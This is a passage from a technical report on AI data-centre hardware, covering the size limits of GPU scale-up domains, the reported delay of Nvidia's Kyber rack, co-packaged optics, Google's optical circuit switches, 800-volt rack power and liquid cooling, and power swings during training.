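Huawei plans much larger systems. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets, for late 2026. Its planned 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 equals the dense peak of a little over six Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which contain fewer than 460 packages. The Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, would reach 30 exaFLOP/s in FP8 with 15,488 chips. That is nearly four times the performance with fewer than twice as many chips, so Huawei is relying on faster chips as well as larger domains.

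### What limits the size of a domain

With one tier of switches and one link from each GPU to each switch chip, a domain can have only as many GPUs as each chip has ports. The GB200 NVL72 uses all 72 ports. Splitting each port in two would make room for 144 GPUs, but Xu and colleagues note that this adds no switching capacity, so each link would be half as fast. Nvidia would need twice as many switch chips and links per GPU to restore the original bandwidth.

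A second tier of switches removes the port limit but adds hardware and complexity. Nvidia says the generation of NVLink in the GB200 NVL72 can join up to 576 GPUs. To connect that many without reducing their bandwidth, each 72-port chip in the first tier would use 36 ports for GPUs and 36 for the second tier. For each link per GPU, the system would need 16 first-tier chips and eight second-tier chips, three times as many as the eight chips needed for eight separate NVL72 racks. Xu and colleagues write that multi-tier networks also need more elaborate ways to route data, avoid congestion and recover from failures.

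Faster signals fade over shorter lengths of copper wire, so each increase in link speed makes it harder to reach the far end of a rack. Engineers can pack the accelerators more tightly, which concentrates heat, or switch to optical links. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia plans to use optical links between the racks of its NVL576 and NVL1152 systems.

Larger domains are also harder to keep running, because they have more parts that can fail and each failure can stop more accelerators. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 2,100 GPU-days. The next table applies that rate to domains of different sizes and assumes that each interruption stops the whole domain for a day.

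| GPUs in the domain | Average running time between interruptions | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 days | 0.4% |
| 72 | 29 days | 3.3% |
| 144 | 15 days | 6.4% |
| 576 | 3.7 days | 21% |

These figures only illustrate the trend. Some of Meta's interruptions came from software or the general network, newer hardware may fail at a different rate, and many repairs take much less than a day. Operators can also plan for failures. For example, an operator can run its programs on 64 of an NVL72's GPUs and keep eight spare, which gives up 11% of the rack's computing power.

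Some failures have milder effects. If one of the NVL72's switch chips fails, each GPU loses one eighteenth of its bandwidth but can still reach every other GPU through the other 17 switch chips. Xu and colleagues explain that a single-tier network can turn off a faulty link and use the others. A torus has to send data around the fault, and Google's routing software allows a packet at most one detour in each dimension before it returns to the shortest route. Google can also use its optical switches to replace a faulty 64-chip cube with a spare, although this takes the cube's working chips out of the job too.

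### The Kyber rack

Nvidia designed Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, to double the domain to 144 packages. The version on display in March 2026 had two chassis of 18 compute trays each, according to Lockwood. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* explains that the trays stand vertically so that more fit. The compute trays plug into the front of a large circuit board called the midplane, and the switch trays plug into the back at a right angle to them. This layout lets the midplane link every compute tray to every switch tray without cables.

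This board is very difficult to make. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* cites an unnamed technical analysis that puts it at 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together. The same analysis says that copper cables would be a poor substitute, since the rack would need more than 20,000 of them and weigh over 30% more. Doubling the NVL72's GPU count would account for only about 10,400 pairs of wires, so the higher figure presumably allows for more links per GPU, which would fit the four-die package that Nvidia first planned. One flaw deep inside the midplane may ruin the whole board, much as a defect can ruin a large die, whereas a manufacturer can discard a single bad cable.

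On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that problems manufacturing the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia had planned the rack for the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap called NVL72x2, which would have placed two current racks back to back and joined them with copper. Cloud companies had objected to its unusual layout and the work of maintaining it. SemiAnalysis expected the optical NVL576 to be late as well, or available only in small numbers. In its view, this left Nvidia with no proven way to extend Rubin Ultra's domain beyond 72 packages, and gave AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU 8i a chance to overtake it.

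Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). The Decoder reported that shares in several Asian suppliers fell sharply, although analysts mostly attributed the drop to profit-taking (*Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*). Suppliers in Taiwan told DIGITIMES that a delay was unlikely to affect Nvidia's chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

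Nvidia's later statements do not settle whether Kyber is delayed. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". The roadmap still has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). But those are dates for chips, and Nvidia could deliver Rubin Ultra on time in the existing 72-package rack. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell more of those racks to make up for Kyber. Its report is specific about the cause and length of the delay, while Nvidia's denial was general, so 2028 is the more cautious date to plan around. Nvidia's standard domain would then stay at 72 packages from Blackwell through Rubin Ultra, and most of its performance growth over those years would have to come from the packages themselves.

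Vera Rubin, which uses the established rack layout, has had a much smoother start. Nvidia confirmed in November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion in revenue from the platform in its first quarter of sales. Kerravala describes this as the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history. The largest cloud companies put the new systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Their experience with the previous rack probably helped.

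In October, Nvidia gave key Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Joe DeLaere, who leads AI infrastructure solutions at Nvidia, said the industry's real bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories" (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). Shared designs may help more manufacturers build the current rack, but they do not make Kyber's midplane easier to produce.

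## Co-packaged optics and domains larger than a rack

Kyber needs its difficult midplane because copper wires can carry NVLink signals only a very short distance. Optical fibre can carry them across a building, but the signals have to change from electricity to light and back. Pluggable optical modules, which usually do this conversion, would use too much power and cost too much to link every GPU in a large scale-up domain. Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the converters in the same package as a switch or accelerator, and uses about a third as much power as pluggable modules.

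### Why faster signals need shorter wires

Copper cables weaken high-frequency signals more than low-frequency ones. High-frequency current flows only near the surface of a wire, which raises resistance in proportion to the square root of frequency. The insulation also absorbs part of the signal, in direct proportion to frequency. A receiver can tolerate only a certain total loss, so doubling the frequency shortens the usable wire by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

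Nvidia has raised NVLink's speed mostly by using faster signals. From the first generation to Blackwell's, the number of lanes (single channels in one direction) grew only from 32 to 36 per GPU, while each lane's speed rose from 20 to 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s). At 200 Gb/s, copper reaches at most two metres (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, 2026), which is enough for one rack or two adjacent ones. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 5,000 copper cables with a total length of just over two miles, or about 65 centimetres per cable on average.

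Rubin doubles NVLink's bandwidth without raising the frequency by sending data in both directions at once over each pair of wires. Nvidia cannot repeat this step, so the next doubling needs faster lanes or more wires. Today's signals use four voltage levels, which encode two bits at a time. Patel and colleagues expect that doubling the lane speed with four levels would take too much power and lose too much of the signal. Using six or eight levels would lower the frequency, but noise could more easily turn one level into another. Manufacturers could also use co-packaged copper, which attaches cables directly to the package to avoid losses in the circuit board. This may make faster lanes possible within a rack, but it would not connect a row of racks.

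Drew Alduino of Meta told an industry forum that domains of more than 144 accelerators strain the practical limits of copper, and that domains of more than 256 will probably need optics (Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026)). SemiAnalysis describes a concept for joining two Kyber racks into a domain of 288 packages, which would need up to 20,736 additional pairs of wires.

### The path of a bit

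With pluggable optics, a bit leaves the chip as an electrical signal and crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board or cable to a module in the front panel. Nvidia puts the loss on this path at up to 22 decibels, which can leave about 0.6% of the signal's power, so a digital signal processor (DSP) in the module has to restore the signal. A laser supplies steady light, and a modulator varies its brightness to encode the bits. At the far end of the fibre, a detector turns the light into a weak current. An amplifier strengthens it, a second DSP restores the signal, and the bit crosses another circuit board to its destination.

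CPO moves the modulators and detectors into a small optical engine, usually a few centimetres or less from the chip. The electrical loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the signal's power arrives. The link no longer needs DSPs, which use about half of a pluggable module's power, and the chip can use smaller, weaker transmitters. Another design, linear pluggable optics, also removes the DSP but keeps the module in the front panel. Patel and colleagues estimate it would cut a cluster's total module power by 36%, less than CPO would, and say it has not yet caught on.

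Most CPO designs keep the laser outside the package, because lasers fail more often than other parts and heat shortens their lives. A fibre carries the light to the optical engine. Some light escapes at each connection, so the laser has to be more powerful, which offsets part of the energy that CPO saves.

Nvidia and Broadcom, the two main suppliers of CPO switches, have used different modulators. Broadcom's modulators split the light into two paths, use a voltage to change the timing of one, and recombine them so that they reinforce or cancel each other. Nvidia's use a silicon ring a few micrometres across. The ring draws in light of one wavelength, and a voltage changes which wavelength that is. Rings take up far less space and use less energy, but a temperature change of little more than one degree can disrupt them. Heaters and control circuits must therefore keep their temperature steady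 beside a chip that produces hundreds of watts of heat.

Ayar Labs, which makes optical engines, tested its ring controls by changing the laser's wavelength to imitate rapid heating. It found no bit errors at simulated heating rates of up to 800°C per second. The result is encouraging, but the test did not include a real processor heating the package.

TSMC manufactures Nvidia's optical engines with a process called COUPE, which bonds an electronic die to a photonic die. The photonic die uses an old 65-nanometre process because modulators and detectors gain nothing from being smaller. Direct bonding keeps the wires between the dies very short, and according to TSMC it provides 23 times as much bandwidth as solder bumps in the same area and at the same power.

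### Optical links for an NVL72

The next table gives the power needed to convert 800 Gb/s in each direction at one end of a link. Dividing this power by 800 Gb/s gives the conversion energy per bit for the whole link, because each bit uses the transmitting half of one converter and the receiving half of another. The CPO figures include the lasers, but none of the figures includes the transmitters and receivers on the switch chips or GPUs.

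| Converter | Source | Watts per 800 Gb/s | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module | Meta's tests | 15 | 19 |
| Broadcom CPO (Bailly) | Meta's tests | 5.4 | 7 |
| Pluggable module | estimate by Patel and colleagues | 16–17 | 20–21 |
| Nvidia CPO (Q3450) | estimate by Patel and colleagues | 4–5 | 5–6 |

In a GB200 NVL72, each GPU sends 7,200 Gb/s over NVLink, which would take nine 800 Gb/s modules. The 72 GPUs would need 648 modules and the switches another 648:

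1,296 pluggable modules × 15 watts = 19.4 kilowatts

1,296 co-packaged equivalents × 5.4 watts = 7.0 kilowatts

The pluggable modules would use about 13% as much power as the whole rack does now. Patel and colleagues assume that a 1,600 Gb/s module costs $1,000, so the same capacity would cost $648,000. A Vera Rubin rack has twice the NVLink bandwidth and would need 39 kilowatts for pluggable modules or 14 kilowatts for co-packaged optics.

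Copper cables need no converters, so they remain the better choice wherever they can reach. In scale-up domains, CPO is useful mainly for connections between racks.

### Switches already in use

Switches with CPO are already on sale for scale-out networks. Micas, a network equipment maker, began volume production of a switch with Broadcom's Bailly chip in 2025 (Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours in Testing*, 2025). Nvidia scheduled its first CPO switch for late 2025, and its Spectrum-X Photonics line entered full production in May 2026 (Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*). In November, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Nvidia's CPO switches, which it called the first large-scale deployment (Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First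 Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*).

The power savings are modest for a whole cluster. Patel and colleagues estimate that, for GB300 racks on a network with three layers of switches, CPO reduces network power by 23% but total power by only 2%, because the network uses 9% of the total. They estimate that total cost falls by 3%.

Removing a layer of switches saves more. A network with *L* layers of switches, each with *k* ports, can connect 2(*k*/2)^*L* GPUs. Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches, the size of Nvidia's largest CPO switch, can connect 131,072. With two layers instead of three, the estimated savings rise to 4% of total power and up to 7% of total cost. These savings are still a small incentive to adopt an unfamiliar technology. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected the pluggable version of Nvidia's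 Spectrum-6 switch to be more common than the CPO version.

Reliability could matter more than power. Meta ran 15 Bailly switches for a total of 15 million port-hours (one port-hour is a 400 Gb/s port operating for an hour). Patel and colleagues report a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours for CPO and about 550,000 for comparable pluggable modules, or annual failure rates of 0.3% and 1.6%. At those rates, a cluster with a million ports would have about 9 failures a day with CPO and 44 with pluggable modules.

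The CPO rate implies only about six failures, all among 15 switches in a laboratory, so it is imprecise. Meta has since collected more than 50 million device-hours of data in a second phase. Alduino said in March that the early results again favoured CPO, but that Meta needed longer-term data to be confident of the failure rate.

Nvidia claims a much larger improvement. StorageReview cites 10 times as long between incidents, and Nvidia now advertises 15 times the network reliability. Lambda's announcement repeats the 15-fold figure without giving failure counts. Its benchmarks do show a median temperature of 36°C for the CPO optics, compared with 51°C for pluggable ones, and 3.8% to 10.1% lower latency. Cooler optics should last longer, but Meta's roughly fivefold improvement is better supported than Nvidia's claim.

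### Repairs, cost and yield

When a pluggable module fails, the network usually loses one link, and a technician can replace the module from the front of the switch. A CPO failure can disable several ports or even the whole switch. According to Converge Digest, Alduino asked, "If a CPO port fails, do I lose a switch node?" Patel and colleagues cite a 0.06% rate of failures that technicians cannot repair in place, each of which disables all 64 of a Bailly switch's 800 Gb/s ports. To replace a damaged fibre, a technician must open the switch and thread a new one through without disturbing the others. Dust in the connectors can also block the light, according to ServeTheHome.

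Vendors have tried to make the parts most likely to fail replaceable. The switches at Lambda have 18 removable laser units. Nvidia describes optical engines that plug into sockets, with sealed fibre connections to keep out contamination. In its Spectrum switches, however, the engines are permanently attached. Nvidia fits 36 engines around each switch chip and uses 32, keeping four as spares in case others fail.

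Near-packaged optics (NPO) is a compromise that puts the optical engine on its own small board close to the chip, usually in a socket. The electrical path is longer than with CPO, but technicians can replace the engine. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, reports that analysts expect NPO to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

Attaching so many engines also makes the package harder to manufacture. If each one attached successfully 99.8% of the time, as in the earlier B300 example, all 36 would work in 93% of packages. The spares should make most of the rest usable. But the package still has to be larger than Blackwell's (110 by 110 mm, compared with 70 by 76 mm), which makes it more likely to warp.

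CPO parts cost less to make than pluggable modules cost to buy, but buyers may still pay more for CPO. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers for one of Nvidia's switches cost $35,000 to $40,000, about half the $72,000 price of equivalent pluggable modules. If the switch vendor adds a gross margin of 60%, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000. Buyers also can't make several module suppliers compete. Common standards for the engines would restore some of that competition, but today's CPO products are mostly proprietary.

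### Plans for scale-up domains of several racks

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 already uses optical links throughout its domain. Nvidia plans to keep copper within each rack and use optics only between racks, starting with the eight-rack Rubin Ultra NVL576, which would have a second tier of switches. Nvidia has built a Blackwell prototype called Polyphe, which SemiAnalysis says uses pluggable modules. SemiAnalysis had previously examined a similar Blackwell design and found that the modules made it too expensive.

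Each Rubin Ultra package in the NVL576 is to send 14,400 Gb/s. If the second tier preserves all of that bandwidth, the links between the two tiers need the equivalent of 20,736 converters of 800 Gb/s. By Meta's figures, these converters would draw 311 kilowatts as pluggable modules or 112 kilowatts as CPO.

If Meta's failure rates apply to each 400 Gb/s of capacity, the domain would have a failure every 13 hours with pluggable modules and every 2.6 days with CPO. As in the NVL72, most failures should only reduce bandwidth.

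SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to build the NVL576 mainly for testing. It does not expect an NVLink switch with production-ready CPO before Feynman, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Jensen Huang told analysts that the NVL1152, the eight-rack Kyber system planned for Feynman in 2028, would be "all CPO", but Nvidia's technical blog mentions optical links only between racks. SemiAnalysis thinks copper is more likely within the racks, but that the plan could easily change.

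*Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's roadmap raises scale-up bandwidth per rack from about 130 TB/s with Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s with Feynman. Today's CPO would not be enough, because Nvidia's 3,200 Gb/s engines carry no more data per millimetre of chip edge than the electrical connections to pluggable modules. Engineers can raise bandwidth by attaching more fibres, speeding up each lane or sending several wavelengths through one fibre. In October 2026, Nvidia showed prototypes that place the engines on the interposer and send eight wavelengths of 32 Gb/s through each fibre. It described both techniques as research and gave no release date. TSMC also plans to move COUPE engines from the substrate to the interposer, where each could carry up to 12,800 Gb/s.

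Other companies want to connect accelerators directly to fibre. Ayar Labs sells its engines as small dies that chip designers can add to their own packages. Its third-generation engine, which uses COUPE, is designed to carry about 13,500 Gb/s. Eight of them around an accelerator with two large compute dies would provide 108,000 Gb/s, or 7.5 times Rubin's NVLink bandwidth. Ayar Labs and the chip designer Alchip have presented such a package as a design for customers to adopt.

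Lightmatter takes a more radical approach, putting optical circuits in the interposer beneath the compute dies so that data can leave from beneath them, not only at the edges. Patel and colleagues warn that this requires redesigning both the package and the compute dies, with higher costs and considerable uncertainty about mass production. Celestial AI, which also puts optical circuits beneath the processor, estimated that its annualized sales could reach $1 billion by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues expect most of that to come from Amazon's Trainium 4, so Nvidia may not be the first American company to use CPO widely for scale-up.

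### Google's optical circuit switches

Google already builds domains of thousands of chips without CPO. Its TPU pods use optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre into another with tiny movable mirrors. Morgan (2026) notes in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* that the technology is not new, and Google has used it in TPU pods since the fourth generation. An ordinary switch converts the light to an electrical signal, reads each packet's destination and converts the signal back to light. A circuit switch passes the light through, so it needs no converters and can keep working when Google adopts faster links.

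However, the mirrors take milliseconds to move, far too long to direct individual packets. Google instead sets the connections for a whole job, which suits a torus because each chip always communicates with the same neighbours.

This arrangement also needs far fewer optical converters. A cube of 64 chips has 384 link ends, and only the 96 on its six faces, a quarter of the total, connect to other cubes. An Ironwood chip can send 4,800 Gb/s in total, so on average it needs optics for 1,200 Gb/s, or one and a half 800 Gb/s converters. Rubin Ultra in a full-bandwidth NVL576 would need 36 converters per package. At 15 watts per converter, that is about 23 watts per Ironwood chip and 540 watts per Rubin Ultra package.

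The torus has low bandwidth between distant chips, but Google can use it to build very large domains with ordinary pluggable modules, so it has less reason to take the risks of CPO. Patel and colleagues do not expect Google to adopt CPO soon. They describe it as the most hesitant of the large cloud companies because it values reliability over absolute performance.

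## Power and cooling limits of a rack

Placing the chips of a scale-up domain close enough together for copper links concentrates their power and heat. Meta budgets 17.7 kilowatts (kW) for a rack of H100s. A Vera Rubin NVL72 draws about 200 kW, and Nvidia announced the Kyber rack at 600 kW. Racks this dense need different wiring and cooling, and some existing buildings cannot supply them. For many operators, though, the electricity available to the whole site is the tighter limit.

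### Rack power by generation

A rack's power rating is the most power it should draw, while its power budget is what the operator expects it to need. Figures for future racks are announcements or estimates.

| Rack | GPUs | Power (kW) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, air-cooled, at Meta | 16 | 17.7 | operator's budget |
| GB200, two racks at Meta | 72 | 98 | operator's budget, close to measured power |
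| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–145 | ratings and an analyst's estimate |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135–150 | rating and an analyst's estimate |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–230 | estimates |
| Kyber | 144 | 600–660 | announcement and estimates |

The Meta figures come from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150-megawatt (MW) site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta splits each 72-GPU domain across two racks and budgets about 49 kW per rack. When its engineers trained a benchmark model with every GPU capped at 1,020 watts, a rack's typical power draw matched this budget. A rack could draw 72 kW if all its parts reached their maximum at once, so the budget is about two-thirds of the theoretical peak.

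For the standard GB200 NVL72, *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a design power of 120 kW, and *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) gives a capacity of 132 kW.

Nvidia has not published a power figure for the Vera Rubin rack. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) puts it at about 225 kW, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW. Spheron, a cloud company, traces the often repeated figures of 190 and 230 kW to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The 40 kW gap between those two figures is plausible, because each Rubin GPU has two power settings 500 watts apart, a difference of 36 kW across 72 GPUs.

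StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives a much higher figure, 330 kW, for racks of this generation. That is probably the capacity of the power supplies. According to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, the rack has four 110 kW power shelves, one of them a spare, so the other three can deliver 330 kW.

The Kyber figures may have the same problem. Huang said in March 2025 that "each rack is 600kW", according to Data Center Dynamics, and analysts have since given 660 kW. Lockwood saw a matching power rack with seven 110 kW shelves, which would supply 660 kW with one shelf in reserve. These figures also predate the report that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra. If Kyber holds 144 two-die packages and each needs as much power as in a Vera Rubin rack, it will draw about 450 kW.

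### From 54 volts to 800

In most data centres, a transformer lowers the voltage of the grid's alternating current (AC) to 415 or 480 volts. The current passes through a backup supply to the racks, where power shelves convert it to direct current (DC) at about 54 volts. Copper bars called busbars carry it to the trays, and regulators beside each GPU lower the voltage to less than 1 volt.

Current equals power divided by voltage, and a conductor with resistance *R* turns some of the power into heat:

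resistive loss = current² × *R*

The next table applies both formulas to a conductor with a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, chosen only for illustration.

| Rack power | Voltage | Current (amperes) | Resistive loss (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 54 | 2,222 | 247 |
| 600 kW | 54 | 11,111 | 6,173 |
| 600 kW | 800 | 750 | 28 |

Five times the current produces 25 times the heat. Thicker copper lowers the resistance, but Nvidia says a 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of busbar. The power shelves would fill up to 64 rack units, more than the height of a normal rack, leaving no room for computing hardware. xpu.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that the older system already had trouble with the GB200 NVL72, whose busbars heated up under more than 2,000 amperes.

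When delivering the same power, a conductor loses about 220 times less at 800 volts than at 54. Designers give up part of this saving to use thinner, lighter conductors. Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026), in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, estimate that moving to 800 volts also cuts a facility's power use by about 5% by removing conversion steps. They note that 800 volts still counts as low voltage under many countries' rules. A variant with separate rails at +400 and −400 volts can use parts already made for electric cars.

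The transition starts with a power rack that stands beside the computing racks and converts 415-volt AC to 800-volt DC. Nvidia scheduled its version for the second half of 2026, and operators can install it without rewiring the building. Bontigui and colleagues expect each power rack to cost $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as standard AC equipment.

TrendForce describes the 800-volt power rack as optional for Vera Rubin and expects widespread use in 2028. A Vera Rubin rack that uses it converts the supply to about 50 volts inside, so at 225 kW its busbar still carries 4,500 amperes. Kyber, by contrast, takes 800 volts directly to each compute blade and has no AC option.

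Later designs move the conversion further from the rack. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a unit for 2027 that supplies up to 2 MW to a row of racks. StorageReview gives 2029 as the target for solid-state transformers, which would convert medium-voltage AC straight to 800-volt DC. High-voltage DC also needs extra protection against electric arcs. An arc in an AC circuit tends to go out when the current passes through zero, which never happens with DC. The specification therefore requires arc detection and connectors that lock while current is flowing.

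### Removing the heat

Almost all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat. The coolant flow it needs follows from

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules. If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through the rack, the flows are:

120,000 watts ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 2.9 kilograms per second, or 172 litres per minute

600,000 watts ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 14.3 kilograms per second, or 860 litres per minute

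Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. To cool the 120 kW rack with air at the same temperature rise, fans would have to move 10 cubic metres per second, a wind of about 8 metres per second through the whole front of the rack. Meta's H100 rack needs about 1.5 cubic metres per second.

In a liquid-cooled rack, water or a similar coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks with narrow channels that press against the packages. Heat has to cross a soft thermal material, the package lid and a second layer of thermal material before it reaches the plate. Each layer adds thermal resistance:

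die temperature = water temperature + power × thermal resistance

Suppose a die may reach 85°C and the water enters at 45°C. The temperature difference across the layers between them can then be at most 40 degrees. A B200 drawing 1,200 watts stays within this limit if the layers' thermal resistance is below 0.033 degrees per watt, but a Rubin drawing 2,300 watts requires a resistance below 0.017. When power doubles, the layers have to conduct heat twice as well or the operator has to supply colder water.

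Hashrate Index lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 as fully liquid-cooled. Water that enters the rack at 45°C leaves at 55°C, warm enough to release its heat to outdoor air even on a hot day. Colder water may require chillers. The air-cooled H100 server in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) stood in a rack whose rear-door heat exchanger received chilled water at 15.5°C.

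The hardest areas of a die to cool are those that produce much more heat than the average. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) cites an average of about 300 watts per square centimetre for AI chips with stacked dies, roughly twice Rubin's average, and 500 to 1,000 at their hottest points. More water in the rack does little to cool these hot spots if heat cannot leave the package fast enough.

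Liu (2026), in *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, used simulations to shape the channels of a GB200 cold plate so that the hottest areas get more cooling. Engineers can also build the channels into the back of the package or the interposer, which shortens the heat's path. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) argues that they then have to design the chip, package and cooling together.

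Meta's site has no water supply for cooling racks, so Meta placed two more racks beside each GB200 rack to cool its liquid coolant with room air. Each 72-GPU domain takes up six racks and averages about 16 kW per rack, slightly less than the H100 racks.

### Power swings in training

In synchronised training, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) states that a GPU can go from peak to idle power within milliseconds. If all 83,000 GPUs at Meta's site each dropped by 800 watts at once, demand would fall by 66 MW.

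These swings are slower by the time they reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that power supplies hold their input current steady for one or two AC cycles, so a facility's demand takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change. But slow, regular swings can be more dangerous than fast ones because generators and transmission lines have natural frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies how repeated changes in demand can make this equipment oscillate.

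The American utility Dominion recorded power swings from a training cycle at about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a grid stability fault. It also recorded an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that lasted about two hours. The owner of the data centre responsible traced the second oscillation to the input stage of its backup power supplies, so smoother GPU workloads might not have prevented it.

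Meta smooths its power swings in software. A small program runs constantly on every GPU and fills idle moments with meaningless arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 watts. The program reduces this arithmetic when it detects that it is delaying real work. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses and slowed applications by less than 3%. However, it wastes electricity. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) adds that software can handle only predictable changes and is generally too slow to counter resonances in power converters or faults on the grid.

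Energy storage avoids the waste. A 120 kW rack that alternates between 120 and 60 kW in Dominion's 2.5-second cycle draws 90 kW on average. To hold demand at that level, a battery or capacitor supplies 30 kW for 1.25 seconds and then recharges. Each discharge takes only about 10 watt-hours, a fraction of what a laptop battery holds, but the storage has to repeat it almost 35,000 times a day. Jensen and colleagues combine filters for fast changes with storage for slow ones, and their software manages the charging to extend the storage's life. They have tested the design on a 10 kW prototype, much smaller than any current AI rack.

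The new power racks can include capacitors for power swings lasting milliseconds and batteries for longer ones. Lockwood thinks the batteries in the rack on display were there mainly to protect upstream equipment from power swings during training. This protection takes up space, so in one design that Bontigui and colleagues describe, using half of the battery slots for capacitors cuts the power rack's capacity from 800 kW to about 400 kW.

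### Rack limits and site limits

Bontigui and colleagues argue that larger scale-up domains require denser racks, because data leaving the rack has to use the slower scale-out network. If that is right, power density limits how far rack-scale systems can grow:

accelerators per rack = rack power limit ÷ power per accelerator

A rack limited to 120 kW can hold 72 GB200 GPUs but only 38 Rubin GPUs, at Vera Rubin's 3.1 kW each. These figures include each GPU's share of the power used by CPUs, switches and other equipment. Older buildings can limit rack power in this way. The electrical panels at Meta's site are rated at 197.5 kW, which is enough for four of its GB200 racks but not for one Vera Rubin rack at full power.

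A different equation applies to the site:

total computing = site power × share that reaches the racks × performance per watt

The amount of computing a site can do depends on its power supply and performance per watt, not on the density of its racks. A supply of 60 MW can run 500 racks of 120 kW or 100 racks of 600 kW, and the two do the same amount of computing if their performance per watt is equal. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) likewise concludes that tokens per kilowatt-hour distinguish competing systems better than power per rack does. Supermicro's blueprint allots 5 MW to 16 Vera Rubin racks, which would use 3.6 MW at 227 kW each, leaving about 1.4 MW for the rest of the site.

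Meta's planners faced the site limit directly. The next table gives their projections for 150 MW, with performance relative to the H100.

| | H100 at 700 watts | GB200 at 960 watts | GB200 at 1,200 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that fit | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Performance per GPU | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Total performance | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Lowering the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 960 watts slows each GPU by about 4% but frees enough power for 16% more GPUs. Meta chose 960 watts, then raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring actual consumption, which added another 2–3%. Some switchboards fed more equipment than others, which could leave up to 10% of the power supply unusable.

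Density can still help indirectly, because a larger domain can improve performance per watt. Ardestani and colleagues credit the larger domain with part of the GB200's twofold advantage over the H100. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims a gain of up to 25 times from Hopper to the GB300 NVL72 on one model and up to 10 times on another. The domain is only one cause of these best-case gains. Nvidia also says that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in a month as software improved.

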